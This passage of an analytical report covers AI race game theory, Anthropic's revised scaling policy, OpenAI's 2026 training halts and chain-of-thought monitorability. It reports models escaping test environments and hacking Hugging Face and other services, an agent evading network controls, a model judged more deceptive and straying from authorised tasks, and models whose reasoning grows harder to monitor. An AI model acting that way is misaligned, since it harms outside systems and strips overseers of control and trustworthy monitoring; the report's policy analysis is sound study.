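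Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguished two motives for racing. Each laboratory wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Anthropic made a similar point about acting alone when it gave up its pledge to pause. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are illustrations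 of the two motives, not forecasts.

### Keeping a rule because a rival keeps it

Developers that meet again and again can retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation can hold a promise together. Suppose two developers have promised to follow the same rule, and with each new generation of models they choose whether to keep it. These are one developer's payoffs in each round:

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops the rule |
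|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the rule | *R* = 3 | 0 |
| Developer drops the rule | *T* = 4 | *P* = 1 |

In a single round, dropping the rule pays better whatever the rival does, although both developers would rather get 3 than 1. Now suppose they play indefinitely, and each will keep the rule until the other drops it and then drop it for good. Let δ be the weight a developer gives the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the rule forever is worth

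*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

Dropping it earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth

*T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

The developer does at least as well by keeping the rule if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the threshold is 1/3, so even a fairly impatient developer keeps its promise. During a capability ramp, a developer might gain a much larger lead by being the only one to break the rule. If that raises *T* to 9 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 3/4. A developer with a δ of 0.6 would then keep the rule before the ramp and drop it during the ramp, even though it was no less patient or concerned about safety.

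Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, applied a similar argument to keeping AI reasoning readable. Everyone might gain if developers kept to architectures that people can monitor, but each developer may fear losing to a rival that doesn't. How much coordination they need depends on the monitorability tax, which is what a developer gives up by keeping to such an architecture. A small tax puts *T* only slightly above *R*. If *T* were 3.1 in the example, the threshold would be about 0.05, and an informal promise would probably be enough.

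A developer's δ also depends on whether it expects another round. Suppose it values the next round at 0.9 but thinks the race may end first with probability *q*, so that δ = 0.9(1 − *q*). It keeps the rule if *q* is no more than 63 percent when *T* is 4, but only if *q* is below about 17 percent when *T* is 9. A ramp can raise *T* and lower δ together, because it is also when developers are most likely to think that one of them is about to win outright. If both know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to keep the rule in that round. Neither then has future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they have no reason to keep the rule there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

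### Hidden breaches and growing temptation

So far a developer has discovered its rival's breach after one round. Rules about training are easy to break quietly, because a rival that buys access to a finished model cannot see what the developer rewarded during training. If discovery takes *k* rounds, the developer that breaks the rule earns *T* in each of them, and the condition becomes

δ*ᵏ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

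The lowest δ that sustains the rule rises quickly with the delay:

| Rounds before discovery | Lowest δ when *T* = 4 | Lowest δ when *T* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed a richer version in which two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, a firm that speeds up gains no lead before its rival responds. In that case, as long as the hazard is not too high, the threat of a race sustains restraint exactly when both firms prefer permanent restraint to a permanent race, and the temptation *T* no longer matters.

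Hidden progress brings the temptation back. A firm that can hide its work for a time *L* builds up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, six months of secrecy is worth three months of full-speed work. Whether restraint survives this depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the proportional gain in profit from a unit of a firm's own capability, and β the loss from a unit of its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarised the danger of racing as a single effective hazard rate:

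- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), restraint cannot last, however quickly firms see each other's progress.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, it can last however long they hide their progress, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.
- In between, provided the hazard never climbs above the upper limit, it lasts only if hidden work comes to light soon enough.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Developers that think the danger is low are therefore the least able to restrain one another.

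Information about rivals increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model but reduces it in Fudenberg and Koh's, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. A developer that learns its rival is close behind may cut safety if it has only one decision to make, but it may hold back if it knows the rival would respond to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for AI companies, which see each other's products every few months.

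If the danger is great enough, *T* falls below *R*, and a developer prefers to keep the rule as long as its rival does. The situation is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, the game defined by the payoffs above. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that label for the AI race. The remaining obstacle is whether each developer can trust its rival to keep the rule. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind tentatively said yes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought such a pause would be very hard to enforce.

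*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models firms that can stop permanently. When trust is low, two firms keep racing until disaster strikes, even though both would rather stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

A rule can also weaken while everyone is keeping it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause agreed between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Neither develops more capable models, but both keep adding chips. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need 5.74 months. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs to both countries only while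 catching up would take at least 6.89 months, which holds for the first 18.9 months of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The exact dates depend on assumed costs and payoffs, but the model shows how a ramp can raise *T* while everyone is complying, which the simple repeated game leaves out.

Simple repeated games fit AI badly in other ways. They usually involve two equal players, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries deciding whether to pause, notes that a leader may pause from a position of strength while a laggard is tempted to cut corners. There may also be a third developer that never promised anything. Retaliation is an odd threat when the rule concerns safety, because a developer that drops its own precautions to punish a rival also exposes itself to the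 danger.

### How much discretion should a rule leave?

Some breaches would be improvements, because the people who write a rule cannot foresee everything and may even make promises that turn out to be incompatible. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considered a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In the example, safety research has to reduce the final model's danger by a factor of about 57. That would take at least 17 months if all computing power went to safety and the research were as productive as Gan assumed. The regulator has 30 months in total, so it cannot keep both promises if the research turns out to be less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. It has to make the promises before anyone knows how productive the research will be.

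A rule with no exceptions wastes what a developer learns later, and a rule with generous exceptions may restrain nobody. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best compromise for a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. The person divides a fixed sum between spending now, *c*, and saving, *k*. Planning ahead, the person wants to maximise

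θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*),

where *U* and *W* measure the benefits of spending and saving, and θ is how much the person will need the money now. Only the person will know θ, and only when the time comes. By then temptation has set in, and the person maximises

θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*),

with β below 1. (This β has nothing to do with the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model.) Someone with need θ then makes the same choices as an untempted person with the greater need θ/β.

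For a developer, spending corresponds to moving fast, saving to keeping a margin of safety, and θ to how urgent speed really is. Suppose there are only two possible levels of need, low (θ_L) and high (θ_H). Amador and colleagues proved that a strict limit, the same in both cases, is best when

β ≤ θ_L/θ_H.

If an emergency makes speed 1.5 times as valuable as usual, the ratio of usual to emergency value is about 0.67. A developer with a β of 0.6, which is below that ratio, behaves in ordinary times as if speed were 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as valuable as usual. That is more than a real emergency would justify, so the developer would always use an allowance meant for emergencies, and the rule should not include one. A developer with a β of 0.8 behaves as if speed were only 1.25 times as valuable as usual, so the rule can leave it some extra room in emergencies.

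When need can take any value within a range, the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. For many common distributions of need, the best rule is just that minimum, with complete freedom above it. If θ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, their formula implies that the minimum should bind in 14 percent of cases when β is 0.95, in half of cases when β is 0.8, and in 86 percent when β is 0.6. When β is 0.5 or below, the minimum should always bind, which leaves no discretion.

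A capability ramp may raise θ and lower β at the same time. A developer may really need to move faster, perhaps to study a dangerous ability before a reckless rival has it, and it will also be more tempted to exaggerate that need. An outsider who sees only the request for an exemption cannot tell how much of it reflects need and how much reflects temptation. The case for a firm minimum also depends on the need for speed having an upper limit. Amador and colleagues found that full discretion is best under some distributions in which extreme needs are common enough. This may partly explain the disagreement between people who want fixed limits on training and people who fear that a single emergency could matter more than everything else.

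An escape clause works better than either a strict limit or discretion if an outsider can verify the need for an exception. The rule can then state what the developer may do in each case, and the developer gains nothing by exaggerating the need. A clause that depends on a published test result comes closer to meeting this condition than one that depends on the developer's own view of the risk. But the test has to measure the actual need, and no rule can list every case. Halac and Yared, who extended the theory to needs that persist over time, noted that some discretion may be best because rules can't cover everything.

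A clause that lets a developer drop a rule if a rival breaks its promise is also useful because it puts the threat of retaliation in writing. But if suspicion alone can trigger the clause, one false alarm could release both developers from their promises.

The savings model fits AI worst in its assumption that the rule will be enforced. Amador and colleagues showed that a person could enforce the best rule by putting money in an asset that cannot be sold until later. A company that can rewrite its own safety framework is closer to a person who keeps the money in an ordinary bank account and promises not to withdraw it.

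## Have AI companies kept their promises to hold back training?

In February 2026 Anthropic openly withdrew the central promise of its safety framework, before it had ever needed to pause training. Later that year OpenAI twice halted some of its training after its models got out of the environments meant to contain them. Each halt lasted two weeks or less.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards for models of a certain ability. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. By its own summary, the company had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" if its safeguards could not keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list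 this language among the things Anthropic has since removed.

The promise was always vaguer than it looked. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to define them once it knew more. A footnote also made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened this exception into a clause about competitors.

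Anthropic revised the policy three times before rewriting it in 2026 and four times afterwards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows changes in both directions:

| Version | What Anthropic loosened or removed | What Anthropic added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests chosen in advance; the sixfold safety buffer; the three-month limit between rounds of testing, now six months | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
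| 2.1, March 2025 | The promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The pledge to pause; fixed safeguards for future levels | A public roadmap, risk reports and some external review |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Access to unredacted risk reports for all staff with regular clearance, now at least 200 people | More power for Anthropic's trust over external review; a duty to disclose redactions |

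There were good reasons for some of the early changes. Testing every three months had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Nobody could say with confidence how large a safety buffer should be, so the science did not support a figure as precise as sixfold.

The change of May 2025 is harder to judge. That month, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards and also decided that level 3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference. That may well be right. But the rule became easier to meet just as it began to apply, which one would also expect if a developer relaxed a rule to avoid being held back by it. Outsiders have little evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

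Even so, Anthropic largely kept its level 3 promise. To meet it, the company built increasingly accurate software that blocks dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It reported that the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost, and that the policy had led staff to develop them. In Kydland and Prescott's theory, a believable promise works this way because people prepare for a rule they expect management to enforce.

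### What replaced the pledge

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It put the more demanding safeguards in the second group, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," Anthropic wrote. It still promises to delay development in some situations, which depend on how far ahead it is or how careful its rivals are.

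One replacement for the pledge is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. The goals include researching unusually strong security and keeping central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of misconduct by staff or other models. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but it promises to try to avoid lowering a goal just because it failed to reach it.

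Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and some that only staff can use, and explains why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has to acknowledge a serious risk even if it thinks rivals would create much the same risk anyway. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on that comparison, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, have to approve the report.

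External review is the weakest of the replacements. Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, although since April the trust can also request one. In February none of the company's models met the bar for a compulsory review, and Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework" for now. Any reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there, and is free to publish criticism.

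Anthropic has also changed its threshold for a highly capable model. Under the second version, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement and set a single threshold, which was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

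In version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic's example of doubling starts from a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined factor of 9. At twice that speed, they would improve by a combined factor of 9², or 81, in a year.

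Anthropic added that the second condition would not apply if AI was doing much of the research but overall progress stayed steady. It reasoned that a steady trend would probably continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration. Measuring acceleration is defensible, but it means models could do most of Anthropic's research without triggering the policy's strictest oversight.

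The biggest difference between the old rule and the new ones is that Anthropic no longer has to stop training when its safeguards fall short. It has to explain itself instead, and it can continue training even if it publishes a report admitting that the risk is high.

### Why Anthropic gave the pledge up

Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The same problem appears in the models of racing. The company conceded in version 3.0 that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

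Anthropic's experience with thresholds was another reason. By 2026 its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. The company added safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the uncertain evidence persuaded few of them.

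The higher levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic pointed out that RAND, a research institute, describes its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". A pause that lasts until a company meets such a standard has no foreseeable end. Anthropic could have written easy definitions of levels 4 and 5 and then met them, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

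Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the pledge created a bad incentive. Declaring a threshold crossed could bring on expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A rule like that can make a company's public statements about risk less reliable, even if nobody at the company intends to mislead.

### Was the policy ever binding?

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. One recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, just as Odysseus was tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Others said that people had made career decisions based on the promise.

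Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But Karnofsky had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and asked who specifically had promised what. The escape clause in Karnofsky's 2024 primer on if-then commitments shows that this view wasn't new, though it doesn't show what other employees said. Several critics objected more fundamentally that a company hasn't bound itself if it can rewrite its promise whenever it likes, however firmly its staff believe in the promise.

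Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to support it. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, keep it but use the escape clause instead of pausing, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody will follow. The escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

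Revising a pledge openly is better than breaking it silently, because outsiders learn what the company now commits to. Anthropic's revision also didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge for longer, since by its own account nothing had yet forced a choice, or replaced it with smaller, binding promises. Williams and Freund suggested minimum spending on the roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of ability.

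Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so the pledge meant little to them. People who believed the pledge had valued it more, and they now have less reason to believe the next one. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

### The White House commitments

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House provide a broader test than Anthropic's policy, which covers only one company. Seven companies made the eight commitments in July 2023, and nine more joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and helping people recognise material made by AI.

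*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

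A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to say little about its security. A high score can also mislead, since it may reflect good publicity or things the company would have done anyway. The study is only indirect evidence about training, because none of the eight commitments required a company to hold training back. Still, weight security is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, and it is where Anthropic loosened its commitments most in its new policy.

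### The incidents of summer 2026

The first restraint of that summer was a response to what OpenAI's staff saw a model do, not to a threshold being crossed. OpenAI had given some of its staff a model built to work on a single task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model did things they didn't want, in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access for limited use.

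The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came to light in early July. The models responsible were taking part in a cybersecurity test, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a limit on release would not have applied to it. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

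Other companies had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta also disclosed an incident.

### OpenAI's August pause

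On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already committed in its *Preparedness Framework* to having adequate safeguards at that level while a model is still in development. It said it would slow work on Astra until the safeguards were in place, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyberattack capabilities.

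Eleven days later, OpenAI gave details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run and much of the other work on Astra were still on hold, although some training and testing continued under stricter controls. OpenAI said this had greatly set back its research.

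Much of this counts in OpenAI's favour. It acted when it could not rule out the dangerous ability, before it had proof, and in September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. It also gave safety research priority for the new, more secure computing environments.

But the safeguards were late, because OpenAI began to require monitoring of all Astra's tool use only after it realised that the model might already have reached the threshold. The framework also lets OpenAI decide what counts as an adequate safeguard. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. By September, OpenAI had judged its safeguards for Astra ready.

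The framework doesn't explain everything OpenAI did, either. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and the model that did had not been classed as Critical. OpenAI was pausing partly because of a danger it had not anticipated in its rules, and it said it needed to go beyond its existing framework. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the same briefing, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar progress elsewhere.

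### The September halt and the ban on live internet access

OpenAI soon had to pause training again. On September 20, an agent practising an information-search task got through a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the pause with earlier misbehaviour on government websites, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) noted that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the separate escape on September 20.

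That day's events are the best available test of a rule OpenAI had announced a month earlier, in August. Under the rule, when monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If the alert was in the most serious category, as a model reaching the internet ought to be, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

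TechSpot also wrote in its headline that the "kill switch failed". OpenAI has since built a central system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researchers' own programs have no stop function. This is a better fix than reminding staff to act faster, because it removes a step that could fail.

OpenAI also no longer allows its frontier models live internet access during training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the ban along with the return to reinforcement learning. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI imposed the ban because it can't yet rely on a model to behave well during training. Models at that stage haven't finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one. Researchers may also run them on a larger scale than customers do.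 OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem.

The ban makes some training harder, since a model learning to search the web now has to practise in an offline substitute. It is also difficult to enforce. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists new paths to the internet among their findings. OpenAI keeps repeating these tests, and a monitor automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has got online.

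The ban covers research and ends when a model passes a safety review for use by OpenAI's own staff. The model can then access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and from then on relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. The ban therefore protects against an untested model escaping, but not against a model that behaves well in the review and badly afterwards.

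### A shelved release and Anthropic's pause

During the September halt, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

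This is good evidence that a result rule can stop a product, because OpenAI applied a standard and accepted the result. It is weaker evidence that such a rule can stop training, because OpenAI had already trained the model far enough to plan a launch. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers didn't wait long.

Anthropic paused some of its own advanced training that summer, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause came six months after the company removed its general pledge to pause. Since April, its policy has stated that it may hold back training even where no commitment requires it, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but a promise is meant to make it pause when it would prefer not to.

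### What separates the kept promises from the others?

The most obvious difference between OpenAI's two completed halts and the pause that Anthropic gave up is length. OpenAI's halts took about 25 days in all, while Anthropic's pause could have lasted years. With task lengths doubling every 110 days, a rival that never stopped would have gained about 17 percent in task length during OpenAI's halts (2^(25/110) ≈ 1.17), and less if OpenAI's staff used the time well. No company has yet held back its main training for long enough to lose a leading position, so we can't tell from the record whether any of them would.

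Cost alone explains the pattern less well, because some of the most expensive precautions attract little attention. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers. If running those models took up half of the company's computing, the monitoring would use another 10 percent of the total. By the earlier calculation for method rules, that would put OpenAI more than five weeks behind an otherwise equal rival, which is longer than both halts combined. OpenAI accepted this cost without making it conditional on what other companies did.

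Whether a company keeps a promise may depend more on who benefits from the precaution. A developer whose models break into other companies' systems faces angry victims, worried customers and perhaps new laws, so containing those models is in its own interest. Screening out questions about weapons protects a company similarly. But protecting a model's weights from a hostile state is enormously expensive, and much of the benefit goes to the rest of the world. The White House scores and Anthropic's revised policy both show companies falling short on weight security.

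A visible incident came before almost every halt. The Astra slowdown began with a test result, but it came a month after the Hugging Face break-in, and another escape had already stopped GPT-6.1's training when OpenAI shelved the model. There are too few cases to tell whether the tests would have been enough without the incidents. Anthropic's level 3 safeguards are the best counterexample, since the company introduced them because of ambiguous test results, without a disaster to prompt them. But those safeguards only required Anthropic to add protections to a model, not to stop training.

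The companies made the decisions themselves in every case, so who decided explains very little about whether they kept their promises. Anthropic's board approved the removal of the pledge, and OpenAI's leaders decided when to stop and when Astra was safe enough. The companies also control most of the evidence. Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish an incident, but the internal safety group settles disagreements about publication. If a company failed to stop a training run when it should have, the public would probably not find out unless a model got into somebody else's computers, as happened during the cybersecurity test in July.

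## Has the rule protecting readable reasoning held?

OpenAI's rule against supervising its models' reasoning is older than most of the published evidence supporting it. The company has followed it since o1-preview, the reasoning model it released in September 2024. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has never deliberately broken the rule, but its models have become harder to monitor anyway.

### How the rule began

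OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave the rule's history in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release of Astra. He wrote that OpenAI saw the potential of monitoring the chain of thought while developing its first reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to what they write before answering. Training that rewards only the outcome gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that writing, so a monitor can watch the part of the model's ability that comes from reasoning. Pachocki acknowledged that a model could still misbehave in ways that need no written reasoning.

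OpenAI designed its product around the rule by hiding o1-preview's chain of thought from customers, so it would not need to make the reasoning presentable. OpenAI also wanted to stop rivals from training their models on the reasoning, although Pachocki described this as a secondary motive. Since hiding the reasoning also protected OpenAI's business, the rule's early years are weak evidence that OpenAI would keep the rule if doing so hurt the company.

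OpenAI's public statements became more explicit in 2025. Baker and colleagues published the experiments in which a penalised model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. That August, in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI said it had put no direct optimization pressure on their chains of thought. In December, it called on the industry to preserve monitorability "as long as possible" and to find out whether developers could safely depend on it.

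In March 2026 OpenAI still considered models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but by September Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

### What the wording leaves open

The gpt-oss model card ruled out direct optimization pressure on the model's reasoning. Pachocki described a rule of "not supervising the reasoning process", which OpenAI has "strived to maintain". Both versions forbid developers from rewarding a model for harmless-looking reasoning, but neither clearly covers the indirect pressure from rewarding answers. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper on monitorability and later joined OpenAI, distinguished between direct and indirect pressure in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

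It is harder to judge whether a length penalty breaks the rule. A developer might subtract a small amount from the reward for every token of reasoning to save computation. The penalty doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, so the developer could argue that it isn't supervising the content. But the model learns to leave things out, possibly including information an overseer needs.

Training data can have a similar effect, as OpenAI found with text written by other models. The forum post *astra is hard to monitor* adds that pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. A model could learn from these descriptions that somebody reads its reasoning, even if it is never rewarded for hiding that reasoning.

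The rule doesn't mention architecture either. Its narrow wording is practical because an engineer can check whether the software that calculates the reward receives the reasoning. Checking for every indirect influence would be far harder, and companies haven't done even the simple check carefully enough.

### Breaking the rule by accident

OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It then built a system that automatically detects such grading and used it to scan earlier training runs. It also investigated whether the mistake had made the affected models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely.

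Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, found the investigation mostly convincing. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. If news of the accident alone had raised someone's estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 2 percent to 7 percent, the investigation would lower it to 3 percent. The conclusion also fits Guan and colleagues' earlier result on narrow pressure.

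According to *astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had also accidentally put pressure on its models' reasoning. The post suggests that this may be why earlier Claude models had more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models did. If so, accidental pressure can do more harm than OpenAI's investigation implies. But the two companies' models differ in many other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

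These accidents don't fit the theory of time inconsistency, because nobody weighed the rule against its drawbacks and chose to break it. They show instead that, until OpenAI could scan its training runs, it had no reliable way to know whether it was following its own rule. Any assurance it gave depended entirely on its engineers' belief that the grading software was working properly.

### What companies disclose

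Outsiders know even less, since they depend on what each company publishes. A paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed four indicators that developers should report. Two concern the reasoning itself:

- Naturalness is how close the reasoning is to ordinary language.
- Faithfulness is how well it reflects the way the model actually reached its answer.

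The other two concern the monitor:

- Detection is how much misbehaviour the monitor catches.
- Uplift is how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning.

The paper audited disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No company reported all four indicators, but each indicator was reported by at least one company. That makes it hard for a company to argue that any of the four is impossible to measure or too sensitive to publish. However, the audit recorded only whether companies had reported the indicators, so a company could fill every gap with weak tests.

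The paper also asked developers to give third parties access to the chain of thought. OpenAI protects the rule by hiding the reasoning, which reduces the pressure to tidy it up but also prevents outsiders from checking what has happened to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety documentation, includes an assessment by UK AISI, which had planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning during its cybersecurity tests. In long simulated cyber tasks, as many as 80 percent of the summaries were missing.

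Reporting on monitorability may become less voluntary in Europe. The 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and publish the results. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that under the EU's code of practice, developers would report this to the EU's AI Office. Pachocki co-wrote the position paper, and by the time Constantin wrote, critics were asking whether OpenAI had ignored the paper's advice.

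### The report about Astra

The dispute began in the first days of September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The article reported that OpenAI had improved Astra with recurrent depth, or looped layers, and that Astra and similar models would therefore reveal less of their thinking. The Information's source didn't think this was necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique much further.

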